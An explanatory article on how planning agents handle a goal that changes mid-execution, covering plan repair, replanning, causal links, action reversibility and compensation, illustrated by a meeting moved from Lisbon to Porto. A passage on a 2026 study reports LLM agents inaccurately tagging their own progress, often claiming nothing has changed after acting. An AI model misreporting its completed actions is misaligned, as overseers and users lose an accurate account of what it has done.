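# Plan repair versus replanning from scratch after a goal changes during execution

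## A goal changes halfway through a plan

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can work out, before it acts, which actions will reach a goal. Most planning methods assume that the goal stays fixed once the agent starts acting. But people do change goals partway through, often because they have seen the first results. The agent then has a half-finished plan for the old goal, and it may already have spent money or sent messages while following it. It can alter the old plan to suit the new goal, which researchers call plan repair, or make a new plan from the current state, which they usually call replanning. Either way, it has to judge which of its finished actions still help and which it must undo.

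An agent's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it carries out. A goal revision is a change the principal makes to the goal while the agent is carrying out the plan.

### States, actions and plans

A planning problem has a state, a goal and a set of actions, which *Plan Repair* (van der Krogt and de Weerdt, 2004) illustrates with a trip to Edinburgh. The state describes the relevant part of the world, such as where the traveller is, when the trains run and what a taxi costs. The goal is a condition on the state, here that the traveller is in Edinburgh. The actions are the steps the traveller can take. Each has preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and effects, which hold afterwards. To check in for a flight, for example, the traveller must have a reservation and be at the right desk. Afterwards, the traveller has a boarding pass and no longer has the luggage. A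 plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one in which the goal holds.

The usual notation goes back to STRIPS, the robot planner that Fikes and Nilsson (1971) described. In its simplest form a state *s* is a set of true statements, and an action *a* comes with three lists: its preconditions pre(*a*), the statements it makes true, add(*a*), and the statements it makes false, del(*a*). The agent can execute *a* in *s* when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the state that results is

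(*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) gives the example of a robot that drives through a door from one room to another. The preconditions are that the robot is in the first room and that the door connects the two. The action deletes the statement that the robot is in the first room and adds the statement that it is in the second. A plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ solves the problem with initial state *I* and goal *G* if the agent can execute every action in turn, starting from *I*, and everything in *G* is true at the end.

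Suppose the agent has executed the first *k* actions when the principal changes the goal to *G*′. The actions *a*₁ to *a*ₖ are the completed actions, and the rest are the remaining plan. The agent's new problem is to reach *G*′ from the current state, which the completed actions helped to produce.

### A meeting moves from Lisbon to Porto

An invented case makes this concrete. A user asks an agent to arrange a meeting in Lisbon for 12 people, and the agent makes a plan with eight steps:

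1. Search for venues.
2. Create a folder for the agenda.
3. Reserve a room, with free cancellation.
4. Buy 12 return flights at 150 euros each, refundable less 60 euros each.
5. Email invitations that name the city.
6. Order catering.
7. Print badges.
8. Send joining instructions.

The agent has just finished step 5 when the user writes, "Make it Porto, same dates." Steps 1 to 5 are the completed actions, and steps 6 to 8 are the remaining plan. The state now includes a list of Lisbon venues, an agenda folder, a room in Lisbon, 1,800 euros' worth of flights to Lisbon, and 12 people who have read that they are going there.

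The message replaces the city and confirms the dates but doesn't mention the number of guests or the flights, so the agent has to fill in those details. Presumably the number of guests stays the same and the flights have to change.

### Kinds of goal revision

It helps to treat the goal as a set of separate requirements. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this in IntentFlux, a benchmark for LLM agents (large language models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools). The paper defines three edits, which add, delete or replace one requirement. The benchmark's users mostly make these edits in conversation before the agent acts, but the edits describe changes halfway through a plan just as well. A fourth kind of edit makes the change depend on a fact the agent has to find out.

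| Kind of revision | New goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | *G* ∪ {*g*} | "Book a dinner for the first evening too." |
| Withdrawal | *G* \ {*g*} | "Forget the badges." |
| Replacement | (*G* \ {*g*}) ∪ {*g*′} | "Make it Porto, same dates." |
| Conditional change | Replace *g* with *g*′ only if a condition holds | "If the hotels in Lisbon are full, make it Porto." |

The conditional kind of goal change comes from *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of web agents. In one example, a user wants a daytime flight, then says that an overnight one is acceptable if daytime flights cost more than 150 dollars extra. The agent cannot tell what its goal is now until it looks up the prices. Other conditions in the benchmark depend on whether something exists, such as an item in stock.

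Researchers classify changes to a request differently. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes additions, revisions and retractions, and defines a revision as the correction of a mistaken request, which is narrower than a change of mind. Its interruptions are designed not to invalidate the agent's earlier progress. The replacements in DynaRev are also fairly mild, since users can replace preferences such as colour or price range but not core requirements such as the destination. The move to Porto changes the destination and leaves a room reservation and 12 air tickets that no longer fit the plan, so it is a harder case than either benchmark is designed to test.

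### Four ways to respond

The agent could carry on with the remaining plan. That would be right if the plan already met the revised goal, for example if the user added that everyone must be free by six and the room booking ended at five. After the message about Porto, however, carrying on would mean ordering lunch for 12 in Lisbon.

The agent could repair the plan, which means making a new plan by altering the old one and keeping what can stay. It would go through the eight steps, replace Lisbon with Porto where the city matters, and add any cancellations and corrections the change requires. The rest of the structure would stay the same, with catering still following the room reservation and joining instructions still coming last.

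The agent could replan from the present state, giving a planner the current state of the world and the current goal and ignoring the old plan. *Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) defines replanning this way, as calling the planner again on the situation the agent has encountered. The new plan might be quite different, sending everyone by train or holding the meeting in an office that needs no caterer. But the planner can still use the agenda folder and the refundable room in Lisbon, because both are part of the present state.

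The agent could also restart by discarding the completed work, or putting the world back as it was before step 1, and only then planning. It would delete the folder, cancel the room, return the tickets and begin again with a venue search. It can't fully restore the starting state, because the airline keeps 60 euros on each ticket and 12 people have already read the email. If the agent instead restarts without undoing anything, as though the first five steps had never happened, it creates a second folder and buys 12 more flights while the first 12 are still charged to the user's card.

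Of the four, only restart discards work already done in the world. Replanning discards the plan but leaves that work in place. People often confuse the two, partly because of the field's vocabulary. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt remark that "replanning" is sometimes another name for plan repair. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) uses "replanning as restart" for a method that abandons the old plan completely. But its definition gives the planner the problem ⟨*I*′, *G*′⟩, where *I*′ is the state of the world after the change, so only the search for a plan starts over. "Planning from scratch" can likewise mean restarting either the work or only the search.

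LLM agents add a further source of confusion, because they carry a record of the conversation and their own past actions, which can be cleared without resetting the environment. In DynaRev, Zhang and colleagues either clear the agent's interaction history and leave the browser where it was, or reset the browser as well. When only the history is cleared, the agent has no record of how it reached the current page, but it is still on that page, with the search done and the filters set. It is close to a planner that never saw the old plan. If the browser is also reset, the agent first has to find its way back to that page.

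### From STRIPS to plan stability

These questions first arose in planning for a robot called Shakey. *Shakey the Robot* dates the Stanford Research Institute's work on it from 1966 through 1972. The robot was a battery-powered, wheeled vehicle with a push bar and a television camera, connected by radio to the computer that controlled it. STRIPS produced its plans, and a second program, PLANEX, supervised their execution.

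Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, explains how PLANEX supervises a plan's execution. For each point in the plan, PLANEX computes a "kernel", the set of statements that must be true at that point for the rest of the plan to succeed. It works backwards from the last kernel, which holds the statements that STRIPS used to prove that the task would be complete. The kernel before any action holds that action's preconditions, plus everything in the following kernel that the action does not supply. Before each step, PLANEX checks the kernels from last to first until it finds one that is true in the robot's current model of the world. If the last kernel is true, the task is done. If the match is an earlier kernel, the robot executes the action that comes after it. If no kernel is true, STRIPS makes a short new plan to reach one of them, and the robot gets "back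 onto the track" of the old plan.

Fikes traces a scenario in which the robot must push three boxes together. Its model of the rooms is wrong in several places. One box is already next to its neighbour, so PLANEX skips that push. A door that should be open is closed, so STRIPS plans a detour through a third room to fetch the last box, and the robot then returns to the original plan for the final push. This is already a form of plan repair that uses replanning, although the task never changes.

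Fikes, Hart and Nilsson later listed three questions the supervising program must be able to answer at every step: whether the actions so far have had the expected results, which part of the plan the robot needs to execute next, and whether it can execute that part in the current state. The list does not include whether the goal is still wanted. *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes the research up to then as work on single robots pursuing single goals in static environments, and suggests ways to relax those constraints.

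In this early work, the goal changed only between tasks. STRIPS could generalise a finished plan by replacing its particular boxes and doors with variables, then store it. In one imagined example, the robot closes a window and turns off a light, and later gets a second task, to close a different window and lock a door. It can reuse the window-closing part of the stored plan. Research on plan reuse grew from this idea.

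The older habit of returning to the original plan also persisted. *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues) argues that this habit dominated the subject for decades, and that researchers who studied single agents mostly valued it as a way to save computing time. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) argues instead that resemblance between the old plan and the new one is valuable in itself, and measures it by counting the actions that appear in only one of the two. Continual planners, which keep revising a plan while carrying it out, face a further difficulty. If the old plan is still running while the planner searches, it is unclear which state the new plan should start from, a problem that *Choosing the Initial State for Online Replanning* (Fickert, Gavran and colleagues) addresses. In the Lisbon case, the agent might order the catering while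 it is still thinking about Porto.

### A changed world and a changed goal

Fox and colleagues wrote that a plan might need replacing either because the world differs from what the planner expected or because the goals change. Most of the research since then has concentrated on the first reason. Babli and colleagues define their formal problem so that the goals stay constant while the state and the known objects vary. Talamadupula and colleagues allow for new goals in their definition, but in their simulated warehouse experiments, the goal is always to pack all the packages, and the disturbances are packages falling off their carriers and forklifts or transports breaking down. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), which deals with planners that break large tasks into smaller ones, also starts from plans that fail because outside events or other agents have violated a precondition.

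A change in the world and a change in the goal show up in different places. When the world changes, some action in the remaining plan typically loses a precondition. For example, a robot cannot drive through a door that has been shut. An agent can catch this by comparing the current state with the preconditions of the actions it plans to take next, and the PLANEX kernels are an efficient way to make the comparison.

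A plan's preconditions can all still hold after its goal changes. Suppose a monitor like PLANEX supervised the Lisbon plan. The kernel before step 6 would require that the agent has a room in Lisbon and 12 guests with flights there. Both conditions hold, so the monitor would detect no problem and the agent would order the catering. The check would fail only if someone recomputed the kernels from the new goal. No action in the old plan supplies the statement "the meeting is in Porto", so that statement would pass backwards into every kernel, and none of them would hold. Even then, the agent would learn only that the old plan no longer reaches the goal, which the user has in effect already told it.

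A change of goal also affects the completed actions. Under a fixed goal, a step that worked is normally still progress, and the agent has to deal with the steps that failed. In the Lisbon case all five steps worked. The flights are valid, and the invitations arrived, so 12 people now have the wrong city in their diaries. The folder is as useful for Porto as it was for Lisbon. The agent can't distinguish the folder from the flights by checking preconditions or the present state, so it has to know what each action was for.

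## Which completed actions still serve the new goal

A planner has to work out what each action is for to build a plan, and many planners record this, usually as causal links. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman define a causal link in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* as a triple ⟨*e*, *p*, *t*⟩, in which the action *e* makes the statement *p* true and the task *t* has *p* as a precondition. In the Lisbon plan, one link runs from reserving the room to ordering the catering, which requires the statement "there is a room in Lisbon" to be true.

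Links can also lead to the goal, because many planners treat the goal as a dummy action at the end of the plan, with the principal's requirements as its preconditions. They treat the starting state as a dummy action at the beginning. An action has a purpose as long as a chain of links leads from it to the goal. Creating the agenda folder has a purpose because the guests need an agenda and the agent will put it in that folder.

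### How PRIAR checks a plan against a new goal

Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, built the plan repair system PRIAR on links of this kind. They call each link a validation and write it as (*E*, *n*ₛ, *C*, *n*_d), meaning that the effect *E* of a source step *n*ₛ satisfies the condition *C* of a destination step *n*_d. The effect and the condition need not be identical; for example, a quantity equal to 10 satisfies the condition that it is greater than 7. If the quantity drops to 8, PRIAR attaches the link to the new fact. A plan's validations together form its validation structure, which amounts to an explanation of why the plan works.

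When the problem changes, PRIAR looks for three kinds of fault in that explanation. Kambhampati and Hendler illustrate them with a plan for stacking block A on B and B on C:

- A validation is *unnecessary* if no chain leads from it to a current goal. This happens to the link between stacking A on B and the goal if nobody wants A on B any more.
- A validation is *missing* if a goal or precondition has nothing to support it. If the new goal is to have A on block D, no step in the old plan provides that.
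- A validation is *failing* if its source no longer supplies the effect, or if another step might destroy the effect before it is needed. If D turns out to be sitting on top of A, the plan can no longer rely on A being clear.

The message about Porto produces two kinds of fault: unnecessary, because nothing needs the meeting to be in Lisbon any more, and missing, because the plan doesn't put it in Porto. No validations fail yet, because the world is the same as it was before the message.

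PRIAR uses hierarchical plans, which break large tasks into smaller ones, and annotates the tasks at every level. The annotations list a task's links to and from other parts of the plan and the conditions that must stay true while it runs. Suppose the Lisbon plan has a "get a room" task that consists of the venue search and the reservation. The link from the list of venues to the reservation is internal to that task, while the link from the reserved room to the catering leaves it.

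When the principal withdraws a goal, PRIAR uses these annotations to prune the plan:

1. It deletes the link that supported the withdrawn goal.
2. It looks at the step that link came from. If the step has another outgoing link, it stays.
3. If the step has none, PRIAR finds the largest task around it that has no outgoing links either, and deletes that whole task.
4. The links that used to feed the deleted task are now unnecessary, so PRIAR repeats the procedure for each of them.

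In the Lisbon case, pruning would remove the lunch order, then the room the lunch depended on and the search that found it. Pruning would keep the agenda folder, because the guests still need an agenda.

Kambhampati and Hendler give an example where the rule in step 2 is too cautious. An agent has two goals, to catch a flight and to read a newspaper, and plans to buy the paper at the airport. If the agent no longer has to fly, PRIAR keeps the trip to the airport because the agent still needs it to buy the paper, whereas a person would buy one somewhere nearer. PRIAR compares links but not costs, so it detects that a step still has a use but not whether that use justifies the step. This matters less for a completed action, because an agent that is already at the airport when the flight goal is dropped may as well buy the paper there.

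When a validation is missing, PRIAR adds a task to achieve the unsupported condition and leaves the planner to work out how. Its treatment of a failing validation depends on whether the planner can restore the condition. If a door has closed, a new task can open it. The planner can test other conditions but never bring them about, such as whether a room seats 12. If the room seats only 8, PRIAR has to go back to the decision that relied on it seating 12 and choose differently. Annotating a plan takes time proportional to the square of its length, and finding and marking the faults takes polynomial time, whereas planning from scratch can take exponential time.

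Kambhampati and Hendler designed PRIAR mainly to reuse a finished plan on a new problem. When execution fails partway, PRIAR treats the failure as a reuse problem and fits the entire original plan, including the steps already executed, to the current state. They keep the executed steps so that if an earlier result has been undone, the agent can repeat the step that achieved it. They describe this only for goals that stay the same, but the checking procedure accepts any goal, so it can also examine completed actions after the goal changes.

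PRIAR needs some care when applied to completed actions, because pruning one removes it from the plan without changing the world, so the room in Lisbon stays reserved. PRIAR does handle the opposite case well. If something the plan was going to achieve is already true, it can drop the step that would have achieved it. In one trace, the new problem requires block M to be on block N, and M is already there, so PRIAR deletes the stacking step and links the goal to the existing fact. It would treat the agenda folder the same way. A completed action can also be a useful template even if its result is useless. The room in Lisbon is no use for a meeting in Porto, but the agent can reserve a room in Porto in much the same way.

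### Failures spread forwards, withdrawals spread backwards

Suppose the user keeps the meeting in Lisbon, but the hotel cancels the room. The catering order and the joining instructions lose their support, because both depend on the room. The venue search keeps its purpose and becomes more valuable, because the agent can pick another hotel from its list. If the user moves the meeting to Porto, that list of Lisbon venues is useless.

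So the effects of a failure spread forward along causal links, from the broken condition to the actions that depend on it. Withdrawing a goal instead removes the purpose of the actions that led up to it, working backward and stopping wherever an action still serves something else. If two of the guests were also going to see a client in Lisbon as part of the same request, their flights would still have a purpose.

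SHOPFIXER, Goldman and colleagues' repair system, handles the forward case by storing each causal link under the statement it carries. When an unexpected event makes a statement false, SHOPFIXER finds the earliest remaining task that needed it and restarts planning from the larger task that contains that one. It freezes the part of the plan already executed. The links sometimes flag a task that still works. If a task needs an employee at a monitoring station and several are on duty, the link records only one, so the task looks broken when that person leaves. Goldman and colleagues accept this because the error only causes some unnecessary planning.

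SHOPFIXER does not handle changes to the goal. Goldman and colleagues explain that they had no good way to measure the size of a goal change, and that PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems, supports goal changes even less well than it does disturbances. A method that only follows links forward from a broken condition would miss the room in Lisbon, just as PLANEX would.

### Triangle tables and redundant actions

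The idea of recording what each action is for is as old as STRIPS. The kernels that PLANEX checked came from a structure called a triangle table, which Fikes and colleagues used to store plans. It has a column for each action and a row for each point in the plan. Going down a column, one can see which of the action's effects are still true at each later point. An extra column on the left holds the facts that the plan takes from the starting state. Here is a triangle table for three steps of the Lisbon plan, with a statement in bold wherever the next action or the goal uses it:

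| | From the start | Search for venues | Reserve a room | Order catering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | **Meeting dates** | | | |
| Before the reservation | **User's card details** | **Venue list** | | |
| Before the catering | **Number of guests** | Venue list | **Room in Lisbon** | |
| At the end | | Venue list | **Room in Lisbon** | **Lunch ordered** |

A row shows what the next action needs, and a column shows what an action is for. If a column has no bold entry, the plan does not need that action.

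Fikes and colleagues used this to cut a stored plan down to the part that a new task required. Their procedure marks the results the new task needs, then goes through the table's columns from right to left. When it finds a column with no marks, it deletes that action and unmarks everything in the action's row, since nothing has to supply its preconditions any more. One pass is enough because an action's results are only used later in the plan. In their example, a new task needs two results of a seven-step plan. The procedure deletes step 7 because it contributes to neither result, step 4 because its results served only the old goal, step 3 because it served only step 7 and the old goal, and step 1 because it was there to make step 4 possible. Steps 2, 5 and 6 remain. Twenty years later, PRIAR handles the same backward spread of deletions in hierarchical plans.

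This kind of check misses some redundant actions. Fikes and colleagues mention that STRIPS occasionally produced a plan in which one action exactly cancelled the one before it, such as leaving a room and coming straight back. The links show a purpose for both actions, since leaving makes coming back possible and coming back puts the robot where it needs to be for the next step. PLANEX skipped both because the current state already matched the state after them. To catch redundancy in general, an agent has to compare states as well as follow links.

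### Sorting the five completed actions

The links give a way to sort the completed actions in the Lisbon case. An action is useful if one of its effects supports a requirement of the new goal, obstructive if one of its effects conflicts with a requirement, and otherwise harmless but useless.

| Completed action | Link under the old goal | After the move to Porto | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for venues | Venue list → reserve a room | The reservation needs venues in Porto | Harmless but useless |
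| Create agenda folder | Folder → guests have an agenda | Guests still need an agenda | Useful |
| Reserve a room | Room in Lisbon → catering and meeting | The user should not pay for an unused room | Obstructive |
| Buy flights | Guests can reach Lisbon → guests attend | Guests need to reach Porto, and the user should not pay twice | Obstructive, unless guests travel on from Lisbon |
| Email invitations | Guests know the dates and city → guests attend | The dates are right and the city is wrong | Partly useful, partly obstructive |

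A room reservation in Lisbon does not prevent a meeting in Porto. It conflicts only with the requirement not to pay for an unused room, which the user presumably thought too obvious to state. The reservation costs nothing until the free cancellation period ends, so an agent might reasonably keep it while checking that a room is available in Porto.

Whether the flights are obstructive depends on the new plan. If the guests fly directly to Porto, the Lisbon tickets are a second set of tickets for the same days. But the guests could also fly to Lisbon and take the train to Porto. The old plan contains no link for this because it never needed one, so an agent that consulted only the old links would treat the flights as useless. It would miss that buying them lets 12 people get to Portugal on the right day, an effect that might still support the new goal.

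The invitations belong in two categories because one action had two effects, so it makes more sense to sort effects than actions. PRIAR's links already work this way, since each starts from a particular effect. The agent can't determine from this sorting whether it can reverse an obstructive action, because that depends on things like refund rules and who has read an email.

### When the present state is enough

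In the STRIPS formulation, two histories that end in the same state leave the same planning problem. A replanner with a complete description of the world therefore does not need causal links, and it can use the agenda folder without knowing who made it or why.

A replanner may not clean up after completed actions that no longer serve the goal. It will cancel the room in Lisbon only if the goal contains a requirement that the reservation violates. If the goal just describes a successful meeting in Porto, a plan that leaves the Lisbon room on the user's card is a correct solution. Even if the agent plans from scratch, the links from the old plan help show which completed actions have lost their purpose, and the agent should consider cleaning up each of them.

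The agent's past actions matter when the goal restricts how it may reach a result. Suppose that after step 5 the user adds, "Get three quotes before you pay for anything." Tickets bought after three quotes look exactly like tickets bought after none, so the agent can't tell from the present state whether it has complied. A planner can handle such goals if the state includes a record of the relevant events. Talamadupula and colleagues do something similar for a different purpose. To make a new plan repeat actions from the old one where possible, they give each action in the old plan a copy with one extra effect, which records that the action has been executed. The planner is penalized for each of these records that is missing at the end. In the worst case this doubles the number of actions the planner has to consider. The same technique could record that three quotes came before a payment,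 but only if the agent had started recording before it bought the tickets or had kept a log it could check.

Other people's plans are another part of history that an agent can easily miss. Talamadupula and colleagues point out that once an agent starts to carry out a plan, others may base their own plans on it. Their model treats these dependencies as commitments, with a penalty if the agent breaks them. Some of the 12 guests may have booked hotels in Lisbon as soon as they read the invitation. Those bookings are part of the present state of the world, but the agent's description of it probably leaves them out, so the agent's best clue that they might exist is that it sent the emails.

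### Searches that were complete for the old goal

How useful a completed search is for the new goal depends on the requirements the agent used to filter the results. Suppose the user asks for a room in Lisbon under 400 euros a day, then drops the price limit. The list of venues is still accurate, but the best room might cost 450 euros and so be missing from it. If the agent recorded the result only as "list of venues", the search will still appear to support the reservation. To detect the problem, the agent needs to have recorded the result as "list of venues in Lisbon under 400 euros".

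What the agent can salvage from a search depends on how the requirement has changed. The following table assumes that the old search returned every match:

| Change | What the old list contains | If the old search found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement added, such as step-free access | Every right answer and possibly some wrong ones | There is still nothing |
| Requirement withdrawn, such as the price limit | Only right answers, but possibly not all of them | There may be something now |
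| Requirement replaced, such as Lisbon by Porto | Some right answers at most | The agent has to search again |

If the user adds a requirement, the agent can filter the list it already has. If the user drops one, the agent can still choose from the list when any acceptable room will do, but it has to search again when the user wants the best one. Many searches return only the first page of results, so even an added requirement may call for a new search, because the rooms with step-free access could all be on page two. The agent also needs to recheck any conclusions it drew from the filtered list, since a remark such as "nothing suitable near the station" can stay in an LLM agent's context after the user has dropped the price limit.

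### What LLM agents know about their own progress

A planner like PRIAR produces causal links as it plans. An LLM agent usually has a transcript of messages, tool calls and results, but seldom a systematic record of why it took each action. It can often infer the reason from the transcript, such as what the Lisbon flights were for. It is harder to work out that a price filter in one search came from a remark the user made forty steps earlier and has since withdrawn. An agent could avoid this guesswork by noting, with each tool call, which requirement the call serves and what it assumes.

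An agent must identify its completed actions before it can work out what they were for. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested whether LLM agents can report their progress. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent with tools helps a simulated customer, and told the agent to end every message with one of four tags: still gathering information, about to act but nothing changed yet, something changed but not finished, or task complete. They determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and inspecting its state. They accepted either of the first two tags until the agent changed something, because the environment's state is the same in both cases.

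Four of the 11 models that ran the full set of telecom tasks hardly ever added the tag. Among the others, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at more than 87% of the checkpoints before they had acted and after the task was complete, but at only 5.8% to 11.5% of those in between. Five models did worst in the middle of the task. When they gave a valid but wrong tag there, 82% to 90% of the time it was for a stage before any action, and the rest of the time it marked the task as complete too early.

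When the goal changes, an agent that wrongly believes it has changed nothing is dangerous, because it has no reason to look for flights to cancel or emails to correct. A wrong tag doesn't prove that the agent believes this, since a model might lose track of the tags without losing track of the task. In one run, GPT-5.5 solved the customer's problem even though both of its mid-task tags indicated that it hadn't started to act.

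Some newer models have the opposite weakness and underestimate their progress. GPT-6 Astra was right at every mid-task checkpoint but at only 48.1% of those after completion. Wang and colleagues calculated these figures after removing a formatting wrapper that had caused their strict parser to reject all of the model's tags. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern, and every wrong tag the three models gave after completion named an earlier stage. This may be partly because some tasks end with a transfer to a human, which a model may not count as completion. An agent that underestimates its progress seems more likely to repeat finished work than to forget it.

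Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 scripted scenarios about scheduling and customer support to ask for a report at a fixed point in each task. For six of the seven models in their main comparison, reports were significantly less reliable before completion than at completion. The errors differed from those in τ²-bench. The models often left out the report or called the next tool instead of reporting, and wrong tags were less common.

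The goal stayed the same in both sets of tests, and the tags are much coarser than an agent would need after a goal change. The tag "Something has changed but the task is not finished" is correct for the Lisbon case after step 5, but it would also be correct if the agent had only created the folder. Wang and colleagues conclude that the software running an agent should not decide whether to continue or stop based only on the model's own reports. The same caution applies when the user writes "Make it Porto". The booking accounts, sent mail and log of tool calls give the agent a more reliable list of what it has done than its own summary does.

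## Which completed actions must be undone

An agent that has a reliable list of its completed actions, and knows what each was for, still has to decide which ones to undo. An action that has lost its purpose doesn't necessarily need undoing: deleting the list of Lisbon venues, for instance, would take a step for no benefit. The agent should undo an action only if two things are true:

- The action's effect conflicts with a requirement of the revised goal or blocks the new plan.
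- Undoing the action costs less than working around it.

Delay and trouble for other people matter here, as well as money. If the principal's new requirement absolutely rules out an action's effect, no workaround is possible, and the agent must undo the action if it can.

The invitations meet both conditions, because twelve people believe the meeting is in Lisbon and correcting them is far easier than anything the agent could do while they still believe it. The room does too, because cancelling is free for now and an unused room will eventually cost its full price. The flights meet them only if rebooking costs less than sending the guests on by train, so the agent can't apply the second condition until it has at least a rough idea of the new plan.

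### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, classify an LLM agent's actions by how far the agent can undo them. The classes concern only effects on the world, because the surrounding software can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier point:

| Class | Definition | Examples from the Lisbon plan |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action does not change the world | Searching for venues |
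| Reversible | Another action exactly restores the earlier state | Creating the agenda folder |
| Compensable | There is no exact inverse, but a further action leaves the world acceptable under the new goal | Buying the flights, emailing the invitations |
| Irreversible | Nothing makes up for the action, or the cost of doing so is prohibitive | None yet; a settled payment would be one |

"No effect on the world" is a clearer label than "idempotent", which normally means that doing an action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Switching on a light is idempotent in that sense, but it changes the world.

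An action's class can also change. The room reservation is reversible while cancellation is free. After that, it is compensable if the hotel gives a partial refund and irreversible if it gives none. Zhai and colleagues assign a class to each tool, so an agent using their scheme on real bookings would have to keep the classes up to date.

They summarise their main claim as "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If a completed action conflicts with the revised goal and is compensable, the agent has to compensate for it, however good its planner is. If the conflicting action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the revised goal. Both statements follow almost directly from the definitions, as the short proof shows. Deciding whether an action conflicts at all is the difficult part. A better planner can sometimes avoid compensation by finding a use for the action, as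 with the Lisbon tickets and the train.

Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio, the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They infer that if the ratio is ρ, on average at least (1 − ρ)*n* of an agent's *n* actions carry unavoidable costs. This follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with one search tool and one payment tool has a ratio of 0.5, but it might search 20 times and pay once. They recommend giving tools a way to cancel and putting irreversible steps as late in the workflow as possible, and this advice doesn't depend on the formula.

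### Compensation comes from databases

Database researchers faced this problem long before LLM agents existed. A database groups related changes into a transaction, which it carries out either completely or not at all. Once a transaction is final, the database can't simply erase it, because others may have relied on it. Gray (1981) compares a transaction to a contract, using a wedding as his example, and writes that people adjust a bad transaction through "further compensating transactions".

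Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, applied compensation to long-running transactions, which hold on to parts of the database and delay shorter transactions that need them. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The system guarantees that either every transaction in the saga succeeds or compensating transactions amend the part that has already run.

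The Lisbon plan is structured much like a saga. Each booking takes effect immediately, and other people act on it before the plan is complete. But a saga needs compensation because it cannot finish, whereas a goal can change when every step has worked and some of the results are still useful. The saga guarantee doesn't help the agent choose which results to keep.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) describes compensation as ranging from ordinary undo to special-purpose transactions that depend on the application. The survey *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* notes that exact reversal is often impossible once a system interacts with the real world, and that researchers have no standard theory of compensation. Correcting an emailed invitation is a highly application-dependent form of compensation. "The meeting is now in Porto, same dates" corrects the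 city and keeps the dates, while "Please ignore our last email" would cancel both.

### Proving that an action is reversible

Planning researchers have studied the exactly reversible case in detail. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, call an action reversible if other actions can lead back to the state in which the agent executed it. Let γ(*s*, *a*) be the state that results from executing *a* in *s*. The action is reversible in *s* if there is a sequence of actions π such that

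γ(γ(*s*, *a*), π) = *s*.

If the same sequence works in every state under consideration, the action is uniformly reversible, and π is its reverse plan.

Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, give the example of a truck that drives from A to B along a one-way road. If roads lead from B to C and from C to A, the truck can undo the trip by driving along them. If no route leads back to A, the drive is irreversible.

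Checking reversibility is at least as hard as planning. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues show this in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (2026) with an argument from their earlier work. They take any planning problem and add an artificial state and two new actions. The first action leads from the artificial state to the problem's initial state, and the second leads back to the artificial state, but the agent can execute the second only when the problem's goal holds. The agent can therefore undo the first action exactly when it can reach the goal, so a method that could always decide whether an action is reversible could also decide whether any planning problem has a solution.

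Chrpa and colleagues ask when a single reverse plan can undo an action in every state where the agent could have executed it. They prove that, for an action that changes only variables named in its own preconditions, such a plan exists exactly when there is one that uses only those variables. An action that changes other variables can destroy information. For example, if the agent saves the new agenda over an existing file without first checking its contents, many different old files would lead to the same new state, so no fixed sequence of actions could restore all of them and the agent would need a backup.

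The theorem is also useful when an agent wants to undo an early action and keep the later ones. If no later action has changed the variables in the reverse plan, the reverse plan still works and leaves everything else as it is. The agent can cancel the room after buying the flights because the purchase didn't alter the reservation. It still has to check that nothing it wants to keep depends on the room.

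Reversing an action can have a high cost even when it is possible. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) therefore calculate the cost of recovery in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, including for actions with more than one possible outcome. In their example, a shopping agent orders an item in its cart. Every action costs 1 except returning an item, which costs 10. To get back to the state before the order, the agent has to cancel or return the item, search for it again and put it back in the cart. This costs at least 3 if the order hasn't shipped and at least 12 if it has. There is no upper limit, because the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it, requiring another search.

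They tested their method on 1,871 actions from standard planning benchmarks, with every action costing 1. They found a reverse plan with a bounded worst-case cost for 383 actions. For another 506, they found plans that would eventually succeed but at an unbounded cost, and 504 of those actions came from one benchmark domain. They showed that 158 were irreversible and could not classify 813. These benchmarks include complete formal models of every action. An LLM agent usually has only a description of each tool, so it will seldom be able to prove whether an action can be reversed, or at what cost, when that depends on something like an airline's refund policy.

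### The Revision Absorber

Zhai and colleagues turn their four classes into an algorithm called the Revision Absorber, which does nothing until the principal changes the goal. It then works in three stages:

1. **Find the earliest conflict.** The algorithm goes through the completed actions from the beginning. At each compensable or irreversible action, it asks an LLM whether the action is compatible with the original request plus the revision. It stops at the first one that isn't.
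2. **Compensate from there on.** It undoes each reversible action from that point to the present and compensates for each compensable one. For an irreversible action it calls a fallback procedure.
3. **Plan the rest.** It cuts the agent's context back to just before the conflict, and the agent makes a new plan from the state that the compensation has produced.

If no completed action conflicts, the agent keeps everything and continues under the revised goal.

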